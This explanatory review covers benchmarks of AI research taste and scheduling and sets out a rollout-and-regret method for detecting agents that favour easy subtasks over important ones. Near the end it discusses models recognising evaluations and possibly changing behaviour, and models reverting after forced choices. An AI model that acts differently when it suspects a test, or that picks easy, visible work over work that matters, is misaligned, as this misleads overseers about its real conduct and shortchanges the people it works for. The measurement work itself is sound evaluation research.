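*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the same executor for every model it tests. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in plain words and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for training AI. The Coder always runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder has to send it back instead of filling the gap. Its reports may not contain conclusions or suggestions. Separate monitors enforce these rules, so a capable Coder can't easily make up for a Researcher's poor ideas.

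The benchmark has eight research tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance. They published a similar task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on that text will predict good-quality writing as well as possible. The Researcher might begin by testing a spam filter or trying different proportions of each language. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

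For comparison, 24 experts attempted the tasks with the same Coder and budgets, at least two experts per task. The best attempt on each task became the baseline, so a model has to match the best of about three experts.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the GPU time that the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time that the model needed. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores and charge the weaker run for its whole budget. Suppose the expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours, and a model first reaches 1.0 at hour 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Another model ends at 0.6, which the expert had reached by hour 10, so its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets √(4 × 0.25) = 1. (Models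 far from the experts' level need an extra step, a comparison with another model closer to their own.)

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the benchmark has only eight tasks and a model's results often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

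Final scores have improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. Opus 5.5 ended only about 14% above the expert, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0. Both results can be true if scores rise quickly and then level off, because a model could then reach the expert's final score in half the time and gain little in the other half. The 2.3 means that Opus 5.5's experiments produced gains sooner, not that its results were 2.3 times as good.

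### What the Researchers chose to do

Older models such as o1 often failed to improve much on their first solution. They typically resorted to *hyperparameter sweeps*, which rerun the same method with different settings. They may have done this because they couldn't generate a better idea, rather than because they preferred easy work. The Coder does the coding, so a sweep saves the Researcher little effort beyond writing a shorter description.

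The type of experiment does correlate with success. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by originality. In runs with a multiplier below 0.5, most submissions only tuned a known recipe, while most submissions in better runs combined several published techniques. No submission contained a component new to the literature, and the experts' submissions didn't either.

Even strong models did little to measure noise in their scores. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A repeat usually adds nothing to the score, so an agent that favoured visible progress would also skip it. But Fable 5.1 still had an estimated multiplier of 1.7, and the tasks have deliberately low-noise scoring, so skipping repeats may have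 done little harm. An evaluator would have to show that the repeats were worth their GPU time before calling the omission myopic.

Fable 5.1 also seldom stopped an experiment partway through. It cancelled about 0.6 per run, compared with 5.4 for the best experts, partly because it packed several training runs into each experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested foresight separately. They showed models 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, each with the results that came before it, and asked them to predict the next score. Repeating the run's last score gives an error of 0.61 on their measure, and random variation accounts for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. A similar test could show whether an agent that keeps neglecting a blocking subtask can tell what the subtask would achieve.

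More thinking may also help. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. In those runs, it often wrote down a numerical prediction for each experiment and the conditions under which it would stop that experiment.

### What a fixed executor leaves out

Splitting the work could handicap a model that thinks better with the code in front of it. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the split and 0.80 without it. The interval for the ratio of the two is 0.69 to 1.67, which rules out a very large handicap but not a moderate one. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs and scored its work about half as often. Quite different habits can evidently lead to similar efficiency, which is another reason not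 to judge choices by the overall result.

The check also covered only Opus 4.8, the same model as the Coder. A Researcher that codes much better or worse than Opus 4.8 might gain or lose more from the split. The best experiment to propose depends on who will carry it out, so the multipliers could change with a different Coder.

In the main test, the Researcher could see its score on a validation set, a sample of the same kind of data as the final test. Real projects rarely provide such good feedback. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid this score and didn't say how they would calculate the final score. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

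Because the score was hidden, the Researcher had to build its own measure of progress, and both models did so in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

TasteVal's largest omission, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, is that it doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. It always gives the Researcher a problem to solve. In the ten-hour project example, they would have told the agent to compare the two training methods and measured how efficiently it did so. TasteVal's multipliers wouldn't show whether the agent would have recognised the comparison as the important part.

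The budget also doesn't penalize some bad choices. It counts only the time when the GPU is busy, so three hours of tidying and documentation would use none of the 40 GPU hours. The 120-hour limit would rarely prevent this, since half of the runs took 48 hours or less. The Researcher also has to use its entire GPU budget, so TasteVal can't test whether a model would know when to stop.

### Schedules that a program can check

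A program can check the answer to a scheduling problem without anyone carrying out the work. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test two planning skills separately. Its 300 workflows each need 2 to 15 calls to tools such as databases and web services.

In the dependency test, the model reads a request and the descriptions of the tools, then lists which calls must wait for others. To find the right answers, the researchers ran each workflow, changed the order of the calls and recorded what broke. A manual check of about 100 workflows confirmed roughly 94% of these answers. The F1 score falls when a model misses a dependency or lists a false one. If a workflow has four dependencies and the model lists five, three of them correct, 3/5 of its list is right and it has found 3/4 of the real ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two fractions, here 0.67.

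In the scheduling test, the model receives the correct dependencies and decides when each call should start, so mistakes about dependencies can't affect the result. A simulator then replays the schedule on machines with limited capacity and records the completion time and the overload. Overload is the excess demand, as a fraction of capacity, multiplied by the number of seconds it lasts. For example, needing 150% of the available memory for 4 seconds adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the overload.

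| Scheduler | Dependencies found (F1) | Completion time | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.839 | 13.28 s | 3.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.807 | 12.63 s | 4.032 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.733 | 12.62 s | 3.458 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.663 | 13.13 s | 4.588 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, told what each tool uses | – | 9.11 s | 2.938 |
| Start every call as soon as it is ready | – | 8.62 s | 5.865 |
| Best simple rule | – | 9.13 s | 2.925 |

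GPT-5 was best at finding dependencies, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ranked sixth of eight at that task, caused the least overload. Within each model, getting a workflow's dependencies exactly right was barely correlated with how much overload its schedule caused (−0.05 to −0.12). Chen and colleagues conclude that strong planning doesn't reliably lead to safe scheduling.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In this comparison, the models had no information about how much memory or processing each tool needed, or how much the machines had. They couldn't have predicted which calls would clash, so the overload mostly reflects how cautious they were. An evaluator who judges choices by what the agent could have known shouldn't count it as poor scheduling.

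With that information, all eight models finished sooner, and seven of them caused less overload. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, roughly matched the best of several simple rules on both measures. These rules ordered ready calls by duration, critical-path length or demand on the machine. If a few lines of code can match the best model, a scaffold might as well have the model find the dependencies and leave the timing to a program.

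PeakBench can distinguish a model that misreads dependencies from one that schedules badly. But every call in its workflows is necessary, so a model never has to choose between an easy call and an important one.

### Two scheduling benchmarks from 2025

Two earlier benchmarks are mostly of historical interest because the models they tested are out of date. Their scoring rules are still worth studying because they have weaknesses that an evaluator could easily repeat.

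*TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 200 requests that each combine several errands, such as checking holiday dates, recommending a destination and arranging a hotel. A judge model split each request into subtasks and reported the share the agent had completed. On the harder requests, GLM-4.5 completed 64.72% of subtasks, taking 35 rounds of tool calls and about 218 seconds. GPT-4o completed 45.08% with 2.5 rounds in about 77 seconds.

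The two models differ in much more than how they schedule, so this comparison can't show that patience made the difference. A better test kept GLM-4.5 as the model and made it call tools one at a time, and its completion rate rose from 63.1% to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute such gains to avoiding calls that rely on results the agent doesn't have yet.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward for completing tasks and running subtasks in parallel. Its completion rate rose from 26.75% to 33.13%, and it finished 14% faster. But its score for picking suitable tools rose too, from about 65% to 81%, so better scheduling may explain only part of the gain.

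The completion rate is a poor measure of myopic selection because it favours easy work, just as a reward for each finished item does. The agents also had instructions to prioritise critical-path tasks, so their choices don't show what they would have done without those instructions.

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested whether nine models could write a valid schedule in a single reply, without tools. Each of the 200 problem levels adds one more dependency, and harder levels count more toward the score. A program checks every schedule and records which rules it breaks.

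When dependencies were the only rules, Grok 4 scored 0.975 out of 1 and GPT-5 scored 0.971. Adding deadlines, equipment downtime and pairs of tasks that couldn't overlap lowered Grok 4's score to 0.183, but GPT-5's only to 0.924. In a more realistic scenario about moving a data centre, GPT-5 scored 0.661 and Grok 4 scored 0.483. GPT-5's average over the two harder sets, 0.792, was the best overall.

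A model that handles abstract rules well can therefore still make mistakes when the same kinds of rules appear in a realistic project. Among GPT-5's invalid schedules, 68.4% of the violations were tasks that started before their predecessors had finished. If an agent often makes this mistake, a bad task order in its log may come from confusion about the rules rather than a preference.

However, Jain and Wetter check only whether a schedule is valid, not how long the project takes. All 120 permitted orders of the seven-task project would pass, including those that put the experiments after the tidying. A newer benchmark, *SCHEDBench* (2026), includes problems where the aim is to finish as early as possible. It also has timetables and nurse rosters in which each broken rule adds a weighted penalty. Weights like these bring a benchmark closer to measuring importance, because some failures can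 count more than others.

### Choosing between research proposals

No program can calculate which project is best in open-ended research, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' opinions. The benchmark, which Anthropic published in August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to identify the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

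Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed about which proposal was better 53% of the time, little more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about.

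To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the remaining answers. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate often combines scores from two people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

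The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 seemed to benefit from thinking longer, since it scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Baig and colleagues wrote the proposals' instructions around questions such as how to test a security measure. They asked the judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did, which caused some of their errors. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had the same question, or about three more correct answers. An agent with this habit might pick the subtask that most literally matches the user's request, even if another subtask matters more.

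### What agreement and citations miss

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so a high score shows only that a model's choices match the experts'. Ten researchers could all make the same mistake, and a model that avoided it would lose points. The filtering also removed close calls, so an agent that does well on the remaining pairs, where one proposal is clearly better, may still struggle with choices that experts find hard.

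Each expert's overall score mixes importance with tractability, which makes myopic selection harder to detect. Baig and colleagues traced 21% of the experts' disagreements to differences in how researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty. A model that always prefers the more tractable proposal will be right whenever the experts preferred it too, and an evaluator couldn't tell from its score that it was following this rule. If researchers rated importance and tractability separately, an evaluator could check whether the model's errors lean towards the easier proposal.

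Judging proposals also differs from choosing one's own work. A model that compares two proposals can prefer the harder one without having to carry it out. It might recommend the decisive experiment to someone else and still put it off in its own project.

Judging research problems by citations avoids relying on a small panel of experts. Parv Mahajan and colleagues posted *TastyBench* on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 as an early attempt to measure how well models pick research problems. They call this skill *strategic taste* and distinguish it from *tactical taste*, which is designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal measures tactical taste.

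The researchers took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by citations per month over the first 15 months. Models then read short descriptions of the papers' ideas, two at a time, and picked the better project. They turned these choices into a ranking and calculated its correlation with the citation ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that citations were the goal. Gemini's score reached 0.525 when it was given each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results, which makes the task easier.

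*TastyBench* describes the weaknesses of this measure. Citations may depend on the authors' prestige or on how much computing power they had. The papers are all published successes, so the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail. There is also no human score for comparison, and people might do just as badly.

Citations can also measure the wrong kind of importance. If the company's comparison shows that the new training method is no better than the old one, the result could prevent months of wasted work without ever being cited, while a technique that is easy to copy may collect hundreds of citations. A model that predicts citations well might therefore have learned to favour ideas that are easy for others to use, which is close to the preference an evaluator is trying to detect.

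### What each benchmark could reveal about a preference for easy work

None of these benchmarks can show that an agent picks subtasks because they are easy, since none varies a subtask's ease while keeping its importance fixed, as a pair of saved states can. The benchmarks can still help rule out other explanations, such as poor coding or confusion about dependencies.

| Benchmark | What it could show | What it can't show |
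|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Whether a model falls back on minor changes when better experiments are available, with coding skill held fixed | Whether the model would pick an easier problem, or spend its time on work that needs no GPU |
| PeakBench | Whether a bad order comes from missed dependencies or from poor timing | Whether the model would put off or skip a hard step when it had a choice, since every step is necessary |
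| TPS-Bench | Which subtasks an agent leaves undone, if someone reads the logs | Whether those subtasks mattered, since all of them count equally |
| R-ConstraintBench | Whether a model can follow the rules about order | Which valid order the model prefers, since all of them get full marks |
| TASTE | Whether a model's errors lean towards easier proposals, if experts also rate difficulty | Whether the model would make the same choice if it had to do the work |
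| TastyBench | Whether a model can tell which published ideas will catch on | Whether the model avoids hard problems, since ease of use may itself attract citations |

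## Building and scoring a test of prioritization

An evaluator can test directly whether an agent favours easy subtasks. This takes four steps: write projects in which difficulty and importance vary separately, save the points where the agent has to choose, measure what each option is worth, and score the choices. The numbers in this section are invented for illustration unless a sentence names a source.

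### Writing the projects

Every project should offer subtasks of all four kinds:

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fix a one-line bug that swaps the two methods' results | Tidy the plots |
| Hard | Run the decisive comparison | Rewrite the plotting software |

If the hard subtasks were always the important ones, an agent could score perfectly by picking whichever subtask looked hardest. *EcoAgent-Bench* avoids a similar problem by mixing tasks that a cheap model can do with tasks that need an expensive one.

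The unimportant subtasks also need to sound important. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask people for the facts that affect a plan. It paired such facts with *twins*, which sound just as important but leave the best plan unchanged. In one task, an early return time for the first vehicle changed the best routes, but one for the second didn't. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. Without the second figure, much of their indiscriminate asking would have looked like good judgement. A prioritization test could include two data-cleaning jobs of the same length, only one of which affects the comparison.

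The evaluator's labels may be wrong, so it is better to measure both properties. The evaluator can forbid a subtask in some runs to see how far the final score falls without it, and require it in others to find out how often the executor succeeds and how long that takes.

Project descriptions can also be ambiguous. For *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) wrote 60 small puzzles for which a program could calculate the best move at every step. Over seven rounds, fresh copies of a language model solved every puzzle from the text alone and listed their objections. All 420 solutions agreed with the program, but the objections revealed gaps in the wording, which Zhang corrected.

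### Saving the decision points

The evaluator then runs the agent on each project and saves the state of the run just before the agent picks a subtask, sampling these points at random from successful and failed runs. Each saved state has to include the files, the agent's history, the remaining budget and anything still running, such as a training job.

Restoring a saved point doesn't always recreate it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other. Yet they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decides when a tool fails.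 Saving that position as well removed every difference. An evaluator should therefore compare restored runs with the original, not just with each other. (None of the differences changed the final grade, though a fixed program stood in for the agent, and a real agent might react to a failed tool in less predictable ways.)

One rollout per option is not enough, because an agent can act differently even when restarted from a perfect snapshot. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through their runs after repeating their recorded commands in fresh environments. This rebuilt 707 of 708 environments exactly. Both models used settings meant to remove randomness, but one still departed from its earlier actions in at least 90% of restarts.

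### Measuring what each option is worth

From each saved point, the evaluator forces one option, then lets an executor finish the project many times. The option's value is the average final score. The same model and scaffold must choose and complete the later subtasks in every rollout, so that differences in value come from the forced choice.

In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models to play games. They collected 1,024 positions from the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, tried every move in each, and let a frozen copy of the model play on four times. Training on the results raised progress across 170 tasks in 34 games by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model's size.

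An evaluator should change Yang and colleagues' method in two ways. Their rollouts stopped after ten decisions. In a long project, that cutoff would favour easy subtasks, because those produce results first, so rollouts should run until the project's deadline. They also rescaled the values so that the best move in each position scored 1 and the worst scored 0. This makes a trivial mistake look as bad as a disastrous one, so an evaluator should keep the original units.

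In a small environment, a program can calculate the values exactly. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for 1,590 decision points in the simulated household ALFWorld by trying each option and having a planning program find the shortest way to finish the task. These values assume flawless play after the choice, so they may be wrong for an agent that makes mistakes.

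Estimating the values from existing logs would take less compute. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one agent would perform from runs by another. The usual method weights each logged run by the probability that the new agent would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability that the old one would. For long runs, these weights become extreme. If the new agent is 10% less likely to take each of 50 actions, the weight is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If it is 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. One run then counts about 23,000 times as much as another, and a few runs largely determine the estimate.

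Using the logs without weights is no better. When Gonuguntla switched models early in a run, about three-quarters of the switches changed the next action. Predictions from the logs missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that didn't happen. That is a small sample from two small models, but the logged runs clearly no longer matched what happened after a switch. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that standard off-policy methods are for cases where nobody can run the new system, but an evaluator with a saved project and an agent usually can run it.

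### Scoring regret

Suppose the rollouts from one decision point give these values:

| Option | Value | Regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Hard subtask | 0.70 | 0 |
| Easy subtask | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Another subtask | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An agent that picks the easy subtask has a regret of 0.25. Choosing at random would give an average regret of (0 + 0.25 + 0.30)/3 = 0.18, so this agent does worse than chance. Agents don't always make the same choice, so the evaluator should repeat the test many times. If the agent picks the hard subtask 40% of the time, the easy one 50% and the third one 10%, its expected regret is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.155.

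Each option's value is an estimate from 100 rollouts. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so each value has a standard error of at most 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two values is therefore at most √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07.

An observed gap has to exceed 1.96 × 0.07, or about 0.14, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A true gap has to be about 0.20 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would therefore very probably detect the gap of 0.25 between the hard and easy subtasks. It couldn't show which of the other two was better, because detecting a gap of 0.05 would take almost 1,600 rollouts per option.

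Noise also makes agents look worse than they are. If all three options were equally good, the highest of the three averages would still exceed the true value by about 0.04 by chance. Every agent would then seem to have some regret. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of the rollouts to find the best option and the other half to calculate the regret.

An agent's score should average over many decision points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Decision points from the same project are not independent, and Miller found that accounting for such dependence could triple the standard error in real benchmarks with related questions. As a guide to the size needed, *OpenGameEval* (2026) ran each of 84 tasks 16 times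 per model and could reliably detect a difference of about 9 percentage points between a typical pair of models.

### Separating bad choices from missing information

Rollouts from a saved point reflect facts that the agent may not have known. Suppose there is an even chance that the data pipeline has a hidden bug, and the agent can either check the pipeline or run the experiments:

| Option | Value with a bug | Value without a bug | Average |
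|---|---|---|---|
| Check the pipeline | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Run the experiments | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Checking is the better choice for an agent that doesn't know whether the saved project has a bug. But if the project has no bug, an agent that checks will get a regret of 0.20 even though its decision was sensible.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates these two sources of regret. An agent that knew whether there was a bug would average (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75. Without knowing, the best choice averages 0.65, and running the experiments averages 0.45. An agent that runs the experiments therefore has a total regret of 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Of this, 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 comes from prioritizing badly given what the agent knew, and the other 0.10 comes from not knowing about the bug. To measure only the 0.20, the evaluator can save versions of the project with and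 without the bug, make sure the agent can't tell them apart, and average each choice's value across the versions before calculating regret.

### Estimating what the agent gives weight to

Regret shows how much the choices cost but not what attracted the agent. A *choice model* estimates this from many decisions. Each option gets a score,

score = *a* × importance + *b* × tractability,

and the model assumes that the agent picks an option with probability e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the options. The evaluator finds the weights *a* and *b* that make the agent's actual choices most likely. Some models return a probability for every option, as those that Liu and colleagues tested did, which gives more information than a single choice.

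Suppose the hard subtask has an importance of 0.9 and a tractability of 0.5, while the easy one has 0.2 and 0.95. An agent with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 scores them 3.8 and 4.2. If these are the only options, it picks the easy one 60% of the time.

A positive *b* doesn't show a bad preference, because the best policy's choices also depend on how likely the executor is to succeed. The evaluator should therefore fit the same model to the choices of a policy that always picks the option with the highest value. If this gives *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, the fitted model picks the easy subtask only 13% of the time. The agent's ratio of *b* to *a* is 2 and the best policy's is 0.5, so the agent gives tractability four times as much relative weight as it should. Comparing ratios is better than comparing weights, because the sizes of the weights also depend on how consistent the choices are, and are near zero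 for an agent that picks at random.

This analysis works only if difficulty and importance vary separately. If their correlation across options were −0.8, the evaluator would need nearly three times as many decision points to estimate the weights as precisely as with no correlation. Easy subtasks might also have shorter descriptions or come first in the list, so the evaluator should vary the descriptions and shuffle the list to avoid mistaking either effect for a preference for ease. The evaluator can then compare pairs of saved states that differ only in one subtask's difficulty, as in the training experiment, to test whether ease itself changes the choice.

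### Crossing planners with executors

To find out whether an agent needs a better planner or a better executor, the evaluator can test every combination. Statisticians call this a *factorial design*. Suppose it gives these average scores:

| | Weaker executor | Stronger executor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner one | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Planner two | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Planner two's advantage is 0.05 with the weaker executor and 0.25 with the stronger one, so the average of 0.15 describes neither case well. Perhaps planner two starts with a hard subtask that the weaker executor usually can't finish. Switching to planner two would help a company with the stronger executor much more than one with the weaker executor.

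The difference between the two gains, 0.20, is the *interaction*. It is harder to measure than a difference between two averages because it combines four. With 100 runs per combination, its standard error is 0.10. Having an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 200 runs per combination.

An interaction can also come from the limits of the test. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to an agent's scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, either one alone raised success from almost nothing to roughly 55–60%, but adding the second helped very little. The remaining tasks may have been too hard. In other cases, the parts of a scaffold hardly interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, and adding up their separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. The planning component lowered scores, which is a good reason to test a planner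 before assuming it helps.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) paired each of three planners with each of three executors on 158 web tasks. Agents without a separate planner had failed all 25 attempts at each of these tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five runs when the planner wrote a list of subgoals.

| Planner | GPT-4.1 mini as executor | Qwen2.5-VL as executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor |
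|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.7% |

Gemini's plans were the best for GPT-4.1 mini and the worst for Gemini itself. But 10.7% is only about 17 tasks, and 5.7% is 9. When the planners wrote checklists instead, Gemini's plans became the worst for GPT-4.1 mini too, and they also changed places elsewhere in the ranking. The models are also old, so this is weak evidence about which planner suits which executor, though the design is still a good one to copy.

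### Why a weak agent may be right to avoid the hard subtask

The best choice depends on how often the executor succeeds at the hard subtask. Suppose the project scores 0.9 on average if the executor completes the hard subtask and 0.1 if it tries and fails. If the executor succeeds 75% of the time, the hard subtask is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, the value used earlier. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the hard subtask is worth 0.26. If the easy subtask is worth 0.45 with either executor, the hard one is the better choice only when the executor succeeds more than about 44% of the time.

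The evaluator should therefore calculate regret twice, once with the agent's own executor and once with a common executor that is the same for every agent. With the numbers above, and the third option still worth 0.40, a weak agent would get these results:

| The weak agent's choice | Regret with its own executor | Regret with the common executor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy subtask | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hard subtask | 0.19 | 0 |

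An agent that picks the easy subtask is choosing correctly for itself, but it would plan poorly for a stronger executor unless it adjusted its choices. To test whether it would adjust them, the evaluator should tell it which executor will do the work and how often that executor succeeds. A regret of 0.25 in both columns would be much better evidence of myopia.

Giving every planner the same executor, as Jaffe and Sherburn do with their fixed Coder, makes the planners comparable, but a different shared executor could change the results. Regret measured with the agent's own executor can also mislead, because if that executor fails at almost everything, every option is worth almost nothing and every choice has near-zero regret. The evaluator should report the value of the best option alongside the regret, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a weak executor for good prioritization.

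### How the test can mislead

A project description can give away which subtasks to prioritize. In Zhang's puzzles, the agent could read records and then travel back in time to change an event, but it couldn't change anything it had already read about. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a record it should have left alone in 56% of runs. When Zhang added a note under every record, including the harmless ones, saying that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rate fell to 1%, although the note didn't identify the record to avoid. A "high priority" label in a project could have at least as strong an effect. The evaluator should run the test three ways: without labels, with the same reminder on every subtask, and with accurate labels. If regret disappears with the general reminder, the agent could already work out the priorities but didn't do so unprompted.

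The agent may also recognize that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and newer models in each family did better. The benchmark's software is public and works with any test built for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, so evaluators can check how recognizable their own projects are. Recognition matters only if it changes the agent's choices, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier findings that its effects varied in size and direction between models. The evaluator should include decision points from real projects and check whether the agent's preference is the same in those as in the constructed ones.

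Forcing a choice can change how the agent behaves afterwards. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text arguing against models' own preferences into the models' earlier output. When they inserted it into Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model went back towards its original preference 48.6% of the time. Across models, going back had almost no correlation with being able to tell that the output had been altered, so asking an agent if it noticed isn't an adequate check. An agent forced to start the comparison might drop it and return to the plots, which would make the comparison look worthless.

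Giving the forced choice as a user's instruction is safer than pretending the agent made it. The evaluator should also count how many rollouts complete the forced subtask. As a control, the evaluator should force the option the agent had picked on its own in some rollouts. If these average 0.45 and unforced rollouts average 0.52, the forcing itself is probably lowering the score.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares alternative actions to train coding agents, and skips any step where the agent would almost always take the same action. That is sensible for training, but a test of prioritization that skipped those steps would leave out an agent that always picks the easy subtask.

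The value of a first choice also depends on the choices that follow it. In the ten-hour research project, starting with the plots has a regret of 22.5 points if the agent then turns to the comparison. Suppose instead that whoever finishes the project never starts the comparison without being told to. Starting with the plots is then worth 5 points, and starting with the comparison is worth 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 5 = 55, because nobody retries after a failure. Starting with the plots now has a regret of 50. The evaluator should repeat some rollouts with a better planner making the later choices. If the ranking of the options changes, the later choices were part of the problem.

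Importance has the same weakness, because some subtasks matter only in combination with others. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself but mattered once the other hidden facts applied. A subtask's measured importance can therefore depend on whether the evaluator removes it from an otherwise complete project or adds it to an empty one. The evaluator should measure it both ways and set aside subtasks whose results differ.

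Finally, the rollouts take a lot of computing time. Fifty decision points with three options each, at 100 rollouts per option, require 15,000 rollouts, and a second executor doubles that. Li, Wang and colleagues' method is much lighter, adding one continuation at up to four points in each training run, but it still raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours.

An evaluator who needs only an agent's average regret can use more decision points and fewer rollouts at each. Suppose true regret varies between points with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the evaluator uses half of the rollouts to identify the best option and the other half for scoring. Fifty points with 100 rollouts per option give a standard error of about 0.032, while 250 points with 20 per option use the same total number of rollouts and give about 0.019. But with only 10 rollouts per option to identify the best one,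 the evaluator will sometimes pick the wrong option and underestimate the regret. A small pilot can show how large the gaps between options tend to be, and therefore how many rollouts are needed.
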